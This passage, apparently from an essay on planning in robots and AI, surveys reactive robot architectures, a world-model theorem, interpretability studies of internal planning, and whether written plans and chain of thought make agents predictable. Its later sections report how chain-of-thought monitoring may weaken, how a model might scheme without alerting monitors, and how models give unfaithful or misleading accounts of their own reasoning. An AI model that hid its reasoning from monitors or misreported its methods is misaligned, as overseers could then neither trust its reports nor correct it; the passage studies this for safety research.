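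A better reply is to give up the idea that all organized action is planned. In *'Yes, and …'*, Sutton (2020) argues that planning and improvisation vary independently, so an activity can involve a lot of both. Surgeons and air traffic controllers improvise because the situation demands it, while still aiming for a successful operation or a smooth flow of traffic. We can test whether a plan controls a particular action by asking whether a different prior intention would have led to a different action. It would have for the coffee drinker, but the neighbors had no prior intention that could have been different.

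On this reply, Bratman's theory explains part of what people do, but how large a part is an open question. Krueger and Salice call everyday improvisation "our default way of inhabiting our world", which supports Preston. However, their argument is philosophical, and only observation could show how much of an ordinary day people spend carrying out earlier intentions.

### Robots that act on partial plans

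Robot builders had arrived at something similar by 1987. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which they developed at SRI International, the renamed institute where Shakey had been built. Its programmers write a library of procedures, each suited to certain goals and circumstances. When a goal comes up, PRS starts a procedure that fits the current facts and chooses how to achieve each subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal. It can also change its goals along the way if it gets new information.

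Bratman and colleagues cite PRS as a system that acts on partial plans. Georgeff and Lansky tested it on a robot called Flakey, which had to navigate and deal with emergencies in an imaginary space station. The test was easy, since Flakey had accurate maps and its surroundings were benign.

Firby (1987), in *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains*, proposed a similar unit called the reactive action package, or RAP. Each RAP pursues one goal, and many RAPs compete for control while the robot is acting. A RAP contains a test of whether its goal has been reached and several methods of reaching it. If the goal is to have a door open and the test shows that it is still shut after the robot pushes it, the RAP selects another method that suits the situation, perhaps pulling, and continues until the door is open or no methods are left. Shakey's executive had to call for a new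 plan when it found a closed door, whereas a RAP handles such failures as an ordinary part of carrying out the step.

By the early 1990s, at least three groups had independently put systems like these between a planner and a fast reactive controller. Gat, who led one of them, explains the resulting three-layer architecture by what each layer has to remember:

- The controller runs feedback loops, such as following a wall, and stores almost nothing. It cannot always avoid failure, but it should detect when it has failed.
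- The sequencer chooses which loops to run. It keeps a record of what has happened so far, but does not search through possible futures.
- The deliberator does the slow work, such as planning a route, while the other two layers keep the robot going.

In one version of the architecture, the planner sends plans down to the sequencer, but in Gat's version the sequencer has control and queries the planner when needed. This is about as close as a robot of the time came to using plans as resources. The resemblance is not entirely accidental, since Gat describes this kind of sequencing as motivated by the way people follow instructions, and cites Suchman, and Agre and Chapman, for the observation that people can manage with very concise instructions.

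### Chapman's charge

Chapman argued that hybrids of planning and reactive systems combined the worst features of both, because planning inherently required a lot of computation, reactive systems were inherently short-sighted, and combining them would fix neither problem. He wanted plans that specify what to do only where the right course isn't clear, and leave the rest to the good sense of whoever uses them.

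Gat's robot Alfred is evidence against the charge. In 1993 it entered two events at an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence contest. In the first, robots had to escape from a furnished room through a door in one of three places and then cross an area strewn with boxes. Alfred wandered around for a minute to find out where it was, then tried the possible doors in turn. It did no planning and came second in the event.

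In the other event, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map of the maze but not its own starting position. It looked for a wall, followed it and recorded each turn until the deliberator could match the sequence of turns to only one place on the map. The deliberator also planned the routes. Alfred was the only robot to complete this event, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby because it had no sensor that could detect one. One person wrote all the code specific to the contest in three days.

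Alfred's planner used simple exhaustive searches, which were fast enough because the maze was small and the lower layers took care of walls and obstacles. The planner in turn made up for the controller's weakness by giving it somewhere to go. McDermott had written in *Robot Planning*, a 1991 survey, that planning is intractable in general, but "a little bit of it pays off". He also thought that a robot that did no planning might do well in its own surroundings but could not connect its activities to ours. We could not even send it to fetch something unless we and the robot shared a name for the place.

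Chapman's charge is stronger where the layers meet. McDermott notes that a planner can save time by merging two errands whose routes are close. But if the controller represents one errand only as moving aimlessly until the light is bright, the planner cannot detect that the routes are close. The layers so need a common description of what the robot is doing. Alfred's programmer supplied one for a single maze, including a separate description of its walls, so the robot did not have to work out how the plan applied to its surroundings.

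### How Brooks's test turned out

Brooks had wanted to test whether real robots worked better with or without planners. The maze contest came fairly close to such a test, although a single contest is weak evidence. According to Gat, no robot built on the subsumption architecture had matched even Herbert's abilities by 1998. Gat concluded that researchers had been wrong to think planning was sufficient for intelligent behavior, but that this did not make planning unnecessary.

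More recent robots have kept the division into layers but changed what is in them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a pair of models. One, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, breaks a task into steps and passes each step to the other as an instruction in ordinary language. The other has learned from data to turn each instruction and the camera images into the robot's movements. In one of the company's examples, a robot has to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash according to local rules. The planning model looks up the rules online and then directs the sorting step by step.

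The model that produces the movements can also write out short steps of its own before it moves. When asked to sort laundry by color, it first writes that white clothes go in one bin and other colors in another, then writes the next step, such as picking up a red sweater and putting it in the second bin.

Brooks expected designers to remove planners from one level after another until none were left, but so far they have not removed them from the top level. The planners still used there differ from the kind he attacked. STRIPS could use only the operators its programmers had defined, whereas a language model can write "put the can in the recycling bin" and leave the controller to find the can and work out how to grip it. Such an instruction is much more like Agre and Chapman's directions to the subway than like a program, and the learned controller supplies some of the interpretation that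 they said an executive would need.

Brooks was largely right that a robot could control its movements by responding continually to its sensors, without a plan that specifies each motion in advance. He was wrong to expect this to take very little computing, since the controllers that do it are large neural networks that need a great deal of computing to train.

The sorting examples are demonstrations rather than the strict comparison Brooks asked for, so they don't show how much the planning model contributes. A fairer test would give the same learned controller the same jobs with and without a planning model above it. The planning model would probably make little difference when the job is to pick up a can in plain view, but a large difference when the job is to sort trash by local rules, because the robot can't discover those rules by looking at the trash.

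## Planning inside networks built without a planner

Engineers built a planning model into Gemini Robotics 1.5. In the 1980s, both sides seem to have assumed that a machine could get a planner only this way. Chapman hoped that a successor to Pengi would learn skills from practice, but he meant those skills to replace planning. Researchers have since found networks that do something very like planning, although their designers gave them neither a planner nor a model of the world. A theorem from 2025 helps explain where the world model comes from.

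### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. They consider a world with finitely many states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probability, *P*, of each possible next state. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities. They assume that the agent observes the complete state, that the probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it has at least two actions.

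A goal is a condition that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence, and a goal's depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. They can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent is a policy that chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

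Under these assumptions, someone who can only give the agent goals and see what it chooses can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to find the probability that a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it, which is 0.7. The robot can meet its assigned goal either by raising its left arm and then having the door open at most *k* times in 20 pushes, or by raising its right arm and then having it open more than *k* times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it can only bet on the more likely outcome. A perfect agent raises its right arm for every *k* up to 13 and its left arm from 14 on. The switch at 14 out of 20 gives the estimate 0.7. By repeating this for every action in every state, the experimenter could reconstruct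 the whole world model without looking inside the robot.

For a perfect agent and an event with probability 0.5, the formula gives an error of at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. An agent that succeeds only half as often as possible needs depth 101 for the same error of 0.1. The agent might also miss a rare event entirely. If the door opens once in a hundred pushes, the formula allows an error of about 0.02 at depth 51, which is larger than the 0.01 probability that the door opens.

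At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it sets no limit on the error. To check whether this was only a weakness of their proof, Richens and colleagues constructed a short-sighted agent that cares only about the state right after its first action. Its choices are optimal whatever the transition probability is, so that probability cannot be inferred from them, and such an agent does not need a world model.

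Real agents will rarely meet the competence assumption, since they fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Although the theorem did not apply to them, a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

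### What the theorem means for Brooks

Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model. The result counts against his expectation that his approach would eventually extend to human intelligence, because an agent that general would have to contain the predictive information he hoped to leave in the world. But the theorem does not apply to Herbert, which could pursue only one goal. Toto, which went wherever a person asked, had a map.

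However, the theorem is about the information in a policy, not the mechanism that produces it. It would hold even for a table that listed an action for every goal and history. The counting argument against universal plans suggests that such a table would be too large to store, but if one existed, it would contain a world model in this sense even though no part of it made predictions. The theorem also does not require the kind of central, symbolic model that Brooks objected to. Richens and colleagues say they proved the model's existence, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

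Later work clarifies the difference between having a model and planning with it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot observe the whole state, provided their success rate is more than half the best possible. The proof uses the same kind of bet. Cifuentes points out that after its first choice, an agent can move at random and still have the best possible chance of success, because the goals have no time limit and it will eventually come back to the door. An agent could therefore pass the theorem's test perfectly by calculating which bet to make, without ever working out a route. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

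Two other papers identify limits on what an observer can learn this way. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if the agent is not competent enough, one can construct a false model of the world under which the same policy would look just as good. The paper therefore certifies the model only for the transitions where the agent is nearly optimal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out that the recovered probabilities may not show which of two simultaneous facts causes the other. For instance, if a lamp is always lit when a room is bright, the probabilities may not show whether the lamp lights the room.

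### Internal plans, stated plans and descriptions

To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look inside it for an internal plan, which is a representation of future actions that influences the network's present output. A stated plan is one that an AI agent writes out in words or in a task list. An observer's description is a plan that someone reads into the agent's behavior, as people did when they watched Herbert collect cans. Any of these could exist without the others.

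Researchers often look for internal plans with a probe, a simple formula trained to predict something from the activity inside a network. If a probe can predict an agent's later actions, the network contains information about those actions but may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, yet the task requires no planning. Until someone alters the internal activity and sees the behavior change accordingly, the probe provides only an observer's description.

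### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Solving Sokoban is PSPACE-complete in general, like the STRIPS problems that Bylander studied.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, with no world model and no search procedure. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and the network updates this memory three times before every move. Networks of this type play Sokoban better than MuZero, a program that searches an explicit model. They also solve more levels if they get extra time before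 moving, which suggested that they might be planning.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Either answer could be "never." Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer, and it did far better than a probe that used the picture of the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

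The arrows also changed before the agent moved. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves kept improving. This is good evidence that the plan develops over time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of selected examples.

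To test whether the plan affects behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those for random patterns of similar strength.

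| Layer altered | Agent's route | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The researchers had to add the "never" pattern again at every step, whereas a written plan needs to be edited only once. But they added the direction only at the start of the long route, and the agent found the rest of the way by itself. After the change, the probes also showed a new plan along the long route.

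Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found the plan in a very similar network without using probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board. They classified 59 as path channels, most of which represent movement in a particular direction. If a "down" channel is active at a square, a box that reaches that square will be pushed down. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

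The network constructs a route roughly as follows:

1. The picture of the board activates path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. At each update, fixed connections extend every route by a square or so, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor going straight over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form.
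4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The connections in step 2 amount to part of a world model, because they encode where a move in each direction leads. The process resembles the spreading signal that Matarić designed for Toto's map, although nobody designed this process.

Taufeeque and colleagues then erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, and the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. They could also change the network's move by altering the channels. For the agent's own movements, this worked in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent when they used a probe to decide what to alter. They conclude that the probes had partly picked up activity that merely accompanied the plan.

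The Sokoban network therefore has a plan even on the narrow definition that Pengi failed to meet. The result supports the causal claim for this network but complicates the design claim, because the builders got their best results without building in a planner, yet the network developed one anyway. The plan also predicts the agent's actions fairly well, partly because nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it.

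### Chess networks that look ahead

Chess had already provided a hint that networks might plan internally. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play strong chess without searching through possible moves. It learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess program that does search. One could see such a network as a compressed version of Schoppers's cache, in which case it need not look ahead during a game.

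*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reports evidence that the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero considers future moves when choosing its next one. The network normally guides a search but also plays well alone. The researchers tested it on puzzles with one clearly winning line: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and copied the network's resulting activity for a single square into its run on the original position. Replacing the activity for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. A probe could also predict the second move from the network's activity. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports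 that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies a great deal between positions.

Even someone who could read the network's look-ahead could not always predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, it would have played the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, but the last layers replaced that move with another. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that met the same criteria and that the network solved.

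The look-ahead was working normally in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could still predict the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved puzzles. Blocking the information about that move made the network even less likely to choose the winning first move. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

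Sandmann and colleagues trace the problem to a preference for safe play. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Such caution is sensible in ordinary games but leads to the wrong move in these puzzles. When the researchers altered activity in a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change produced 519 new solutions and 129 new failures, so caution had helped with some of those puzzles.

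In the forgotten puzzles, the internal plan affects the network's output, but something else in the network outweighs it. An observer who knew only the plan would have predicted a sacrifice, but the network played a quiet move. The network had represented the board correctly, unlike Shakey, whose plan failed because it assumed something false about the world.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

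Language models produce text one word or part of a word at a time, which might suggest that they improvise. In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the model's features, which are patterns of activity that people can match with a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, so the model was preparing for the rhyme as it wrote. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

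The researchers could also insert a word of their own. For a first line ending in "a reader's delight", the model had written about books stacked to the ceiling. When they activated the features for "green" at the line break, it described shelves of stories as "vibrant and green", which does not rhyme with "delight". In the original couplet, steering the model towards "green" worked only at the line break.

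Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. An observer who knew the planned word would know how the line was likely to end, but much less about the words before it.

In 2026, several groups looked for the same mechanism in models whose internal workings anyone can study. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes to test whether they could read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. They then ran the model on a first line with a different rhyme and copied its activity at the line break into the original run. If the model used that activity, its second line should end in the other rhyme. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues tried to change the rhyme by adding a pattern of activity that represents a different one. The table combines these results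 with Anthropic's.

| Model | Could researchers read the rhyme at the line break? | Did altering activity there change the ending? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | In about half of the poems | Yes, in 70 percent of cases across 25 poems |
| Gemma2 9B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Little sign of it | No |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63 percent of samples |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
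| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

A probe can read the rhyme at the line break in the last two models, but the models do not use it there, so a probe alone is not enough to show planning. Instead, they use the last word of the first line while writing the second. They can rhyme this way, much as Pengi could kick the right ice cube because of where it was on the board. They may still choose a rhyming word partway through the line, which this test would not detect. Ma and Rui's patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63 percent figure is uncertain, but the contrast between the models is clear.

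Hanna and Ameisen define a plan more strictly than Ma and Rui do. They require that a representation of a future word cause the model to produce that word and also shape the text before it so that the word fits. They tested this on much shorter plans, using Qwen-3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" rather than "a" because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest one they analyzed, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose "an" when "an" was correct. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and removing them made "an" less likely.

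A simpler explanation would be that the model has merely learned to associate "accountant" with "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the "accountant" features while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect was then much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate steps, including features that promote "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this explanation is less plausible when models choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number they have yet to write, which they also do. In couplets, however, the same family of models often identified a rhyme in advance but did little to prepare the line for it. The rabbit couplet is therefore good evidence of what one model can do, but it tells us little about language models in general.

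### When a model explains itself

None of the networks in these experiments stated a plan. The Sokoban and chess networks cannot produce language, and Claude did not write out its planned rhymes in advance. Someone who read only a language model's output would have missed its internal plan. Hanna and Ameisen consider this a safety risk because a model might scheme without alerting people who monitor its text.

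A model's account of its own methods can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the model, one set of features approximated the sum as about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers think it learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, separately from learning to add. Brooks had used the patients with divided brains to make a similar point about people.

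The addition example is about an explanation given afterwards, so it does not show that plans stated in advance are equally unreliable. An agent that writes a plan before acting can read it at every later step, so the plan can influence its actions even if it began as an imitation of how people write plans. Researchers can test how well such a plan matches the agent's actions without looking inside the network.

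## The argument that plans make an AI predictable

If an AI agent writes down what it intends to do, it seems that people should be able to read the plan and know what to expect. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, published online in 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give this as a reason to prefer agents that keep their beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary language. They do not discuss every premise the argument needs.

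### Agents that keep their plans in English

In their terms, a language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and stores sentences in files between calls. Some sentences serve as the agent's beliefs, and others as its desires, plans or observations. The program sets each sentence's role by controlling when the model receives it and what the model has to do with it.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with language agents in 2023. Each agent began with a written backstory. The program logged everything the agent observed, had the model rate the entries for importance, and used the relevant ones to plan the next day in detail. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him. Anyone who had read that goal could have predicted roughly how he would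 spend his time.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents are predictable "according to the laws of folk psychology", the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want and believe. They make a similar claim in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). They contrast these agents with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go and once made a winning move that live commentators took for a mistake. They accept that the language model inside a language agent is hard to interpret, but so are a person's neurons, and people still predict one another.

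Carlsmith estimated in 2021 that if people develop artificial general intelligence, there is about a 10 percent chance that they will catastrophically lose control of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that language agents could reduce this chance to 0.05 percent, or to 1.9 percent on more modest assumptions, partly because overseers who read that an agent was planning to seize power could disable it. They got these figures by dividing three of Carlsmith's probabilities by factors they chose themselves, so the figures reflect their confidence in the argument and are not evidence for it.

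One of their examples shows a gap in the argument. A language agent running a seabed-mining submersible, out of contact with people, meets an unknown form of intelligent life that the mining harms. They concede that the agent might dangerously carry on mining, but expect it to write down intelligible reasons either way. Someone who later recovered the files could explain the decision, but nobody could have predicted it from the original plan, which did not mention the creatures.

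Explaining a plan and predicting it are different problems, even in simple cases. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) call a plan explicable if it is close to what an observer would expect given the goal, and predictable if few ways of completing it remain once the observer has seen the beginning. If a robot can reach its goal by two equally short routes, both are explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one it will take. A robot with a protruding arm may take a detour that looks senseless, but once it has started, it may have only one way to continue.

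According to Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Inchul Yum accepts in the published reply that language agents are easier to align with human values, but worries that this also makes them easier to misuse. Their exchange therefore does not test the claim that plans make an AI predictable.

### What the argument assumes

To get from a written plan to a prediction, one needs four premises. The critics of the 1980s raised an objection to each.

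| Premise | Objection | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a plan | Pengi and Herbert behaved in an organized way without one | A language agent's plan is in a file, and one can edit the file to see whether the behavior changes |
| Observers can read it | What words mean depends on a situation the reader may not share | Observers can read the agent's record of the situation too |
| It fixes action at the level they care about | No plan can specify everything, and a player told "Turn left!" may rightly turn right | Observers rarely need every step |
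| Departures are rare, bounded or announced | The world changes, and a sensible agent takes opportunities its plan never mentioned | The program can require a new written plan before the agent does anything different |

The reply about files supports only part of the argument. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the architecture enforces the role of the stored sentences. The architecture can ensure that the model receives the plan, but how the plan is used depends on the model. An agent could have a legible plan in its files and act on something else.

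They do consider whether the model might pursue goals of its own. They answer that nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent, and that it cannot learn while the agent is running, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first point is weaker now because developers train models specifically to work as agents. The point about memory is stronger, but a model might also arrive at the same scheme again whenever it met the same situation, just as Pengi could make four coordinated moves without storing the sequence.

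*From Plan to Action* (2026) notes that studies of planning agents have mostly measured whether the task succeeded, and have implicitly assumed that the agents would follow their plans. Smallville's residents could revise their plans during the day. Announcing each revision keeps the latest plan accurate, but doesn't help a reader who saw only the morning's plan. If an agent rewrites its plan every few seconds, its plans help predict only the next few seconds of its behavior.

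### Whether the text can be trusted

A newer version of the argument concerns the chain of thought, the text that reasoning models write before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect real plans in this text, at least for hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass information upward through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to go through the text. People can usually understand this text because models learned language from human writing.

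Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model that could do something harmful without writing any reasoning may still write some out of habit, but the habit could disappear. They claim much less than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Even on a hard task, the text might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, and some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning.

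OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* provides the best evidence for reading a model's reasoning. It reports that monitors with access to the reasoning did far better than those that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Most of the leading reasoning models it covers were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning made monitoring easier.

However, models are becoming less dependent on this text. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. They expect monitoring through the text to get harder as models improve, though they call their measures of both abilities imperfect. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought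 Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports from its own tests that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The premise that observers can read the plan holds fairly well for many models, but this depends on how developers build and train them. Once a model can do a task without writing anything down, Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity is no longer a reason to think its written plan is accurate, though the plan may still be accurate.

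### Steps, outcomes and exclusions

How much a plan helps with prediction depends heavily on whether someone wants to know the agent's next step, the outcome, or what the agent will not do.

An agent's steps are hardest to predict when the agent is more capable than the observer. The article *Vingean uncertainty* uses the chess computer Deep Blue to explain why. If you could work out exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. You could still predict a move by reading the computer's choice before it plays, but only one move at a time, as with Vera and Simon's chess master.

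The outcome can be much easier to predict than the individual moves. In the article's thought experiment, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. At any turn, you are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's move as about Deep Blue's, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a merit you missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. To predict the result, you need to know the agent's goal and that the agent is good at achieving it, and a detailed plan adds little.

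Safety often depends most on predicting what an agent will not do, and a plan alone is weak evidence of that because, as Suchman points out, every instruction has an unwritten "et cetera". If a robot's plan for delivering a parcel doesn't mention the server room, that may be because the robot will stay out of it or because the plan omits most of the route. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives a case where such a prediction is safe. A beginner playing a strong chess program cannot imagine all its possible moves, but knows that it will not upset the board, because it has no arm. The beginner needs no information about the program's plans to know this. Yudkowsky adds that every game is part of a much more complicated world, so it would be harder to rule out actions by an agent that could act outside the game.

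### Measuring what a plan tells an observer

We can define a plan's predictive value as the amount by which it reduces an observer's uncertainty about the agent's actions:

predictive value = H(A|S) − H(A|S,P).

Here *A* is what the agent does, *S* is what the observer already knows about the situation, and *P* is the plan. *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If the possible actions have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity to measure how much a model's reasoning reveals about its output.

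In an invented example, a robot delivers one parcel a day to one of four rooms, numbered in order around a courtyard. Each morning it writes down which room it will go to. An observer who hasn't seen this plan thinks each room equally likely, so the observer's uncertainty is two bits.

| How the robot treats its plan | Uncertainty left after reading it (bits) | Predictive value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
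| It always goes to the stated room | 0 | 2 |
| It goes there 95 percent of the time, and otherwise to any of the other three | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| It goes there 80 percent of the time, and otherwise to any of the other three | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| It goes there 80 percent of the time, and otherwise to the next room clockwise | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| It changes its mind 20 percent of the time, but writes down the new room before leaving | 0 | 2 |

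A plan that is right four times out of five has lost more than half its predictive value, because the observer can't rule out any of the four rooms. If the robot departs from the plan only by going one room too far, the plan's predictive value is higher, and the observer can rule out two rooms. In the last row, the value is two bits only for someone who reads the updated plan. For someone who read only the morning's plan, the value is still 0.96 bits if the new room could be any of the others.

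The measure is an average, so it is a poor guide to rare events. If one trip in a thousand ends in the server room, the observer's uncertainty about whether today's trip will end there is only about 0.011 bits, so a plan that never reveals these trips could still score almost perfectly. More generally, Anwar and colleagues point out that the text may reveal something about the output but nothing about the property the observer cares about, such as whether the code cheats on a test. They prove that, for an ideal monitor, reading the text can raise the accuracy of predicting such a property by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information the text gives about that property, measured with natural logarithms. If *I* is 0.02, the gain cannot exceed 20 percentage points. A real monitor may do worse because it misreads the text or misjudges the behavior it is looking for.

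Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something similar for models' explanations of their own answers. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Other models then guessed its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap between the accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. Going from 80 to 85 percent correct, for example, would close 25 percent of the gap.

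They also found that between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. These were explanations of single answers rather than plans for long tasks, but they suggest that a model's explanation can be informative on average and still be badly wrong in a particular case.

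### Predictable without a plan, unpredictable with one

A plan's predictive value is also different from the agent's predictability. A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. Anyone who knows this rule and the temperature knows what the thermostat will do, so H(A|S), the uncertainty about its action given the situation, is zero and no plan could reduce it.

Conversely, an agent can follow a readable plan and still be unpredictable. Suppose the delivery robot writes, "I will roll a four-sided die and go to the room with that number," and always does so. An observer who reads the plan still faces two bits of uncertainty about where the robot will go. A more realistic example is a plan to negotiate the best price one can get. An agent may follow it faithfully through a dozen offers that nobody could have listed beforehand, because each one depends on what the other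 side says.

The thermostat is predictable because it has few possible actions and chooses between them by a simple rule that the observer knows. A designer who wants a predictable agent can try to use a plan to give it these properties directly.

### Plans that a program enforces

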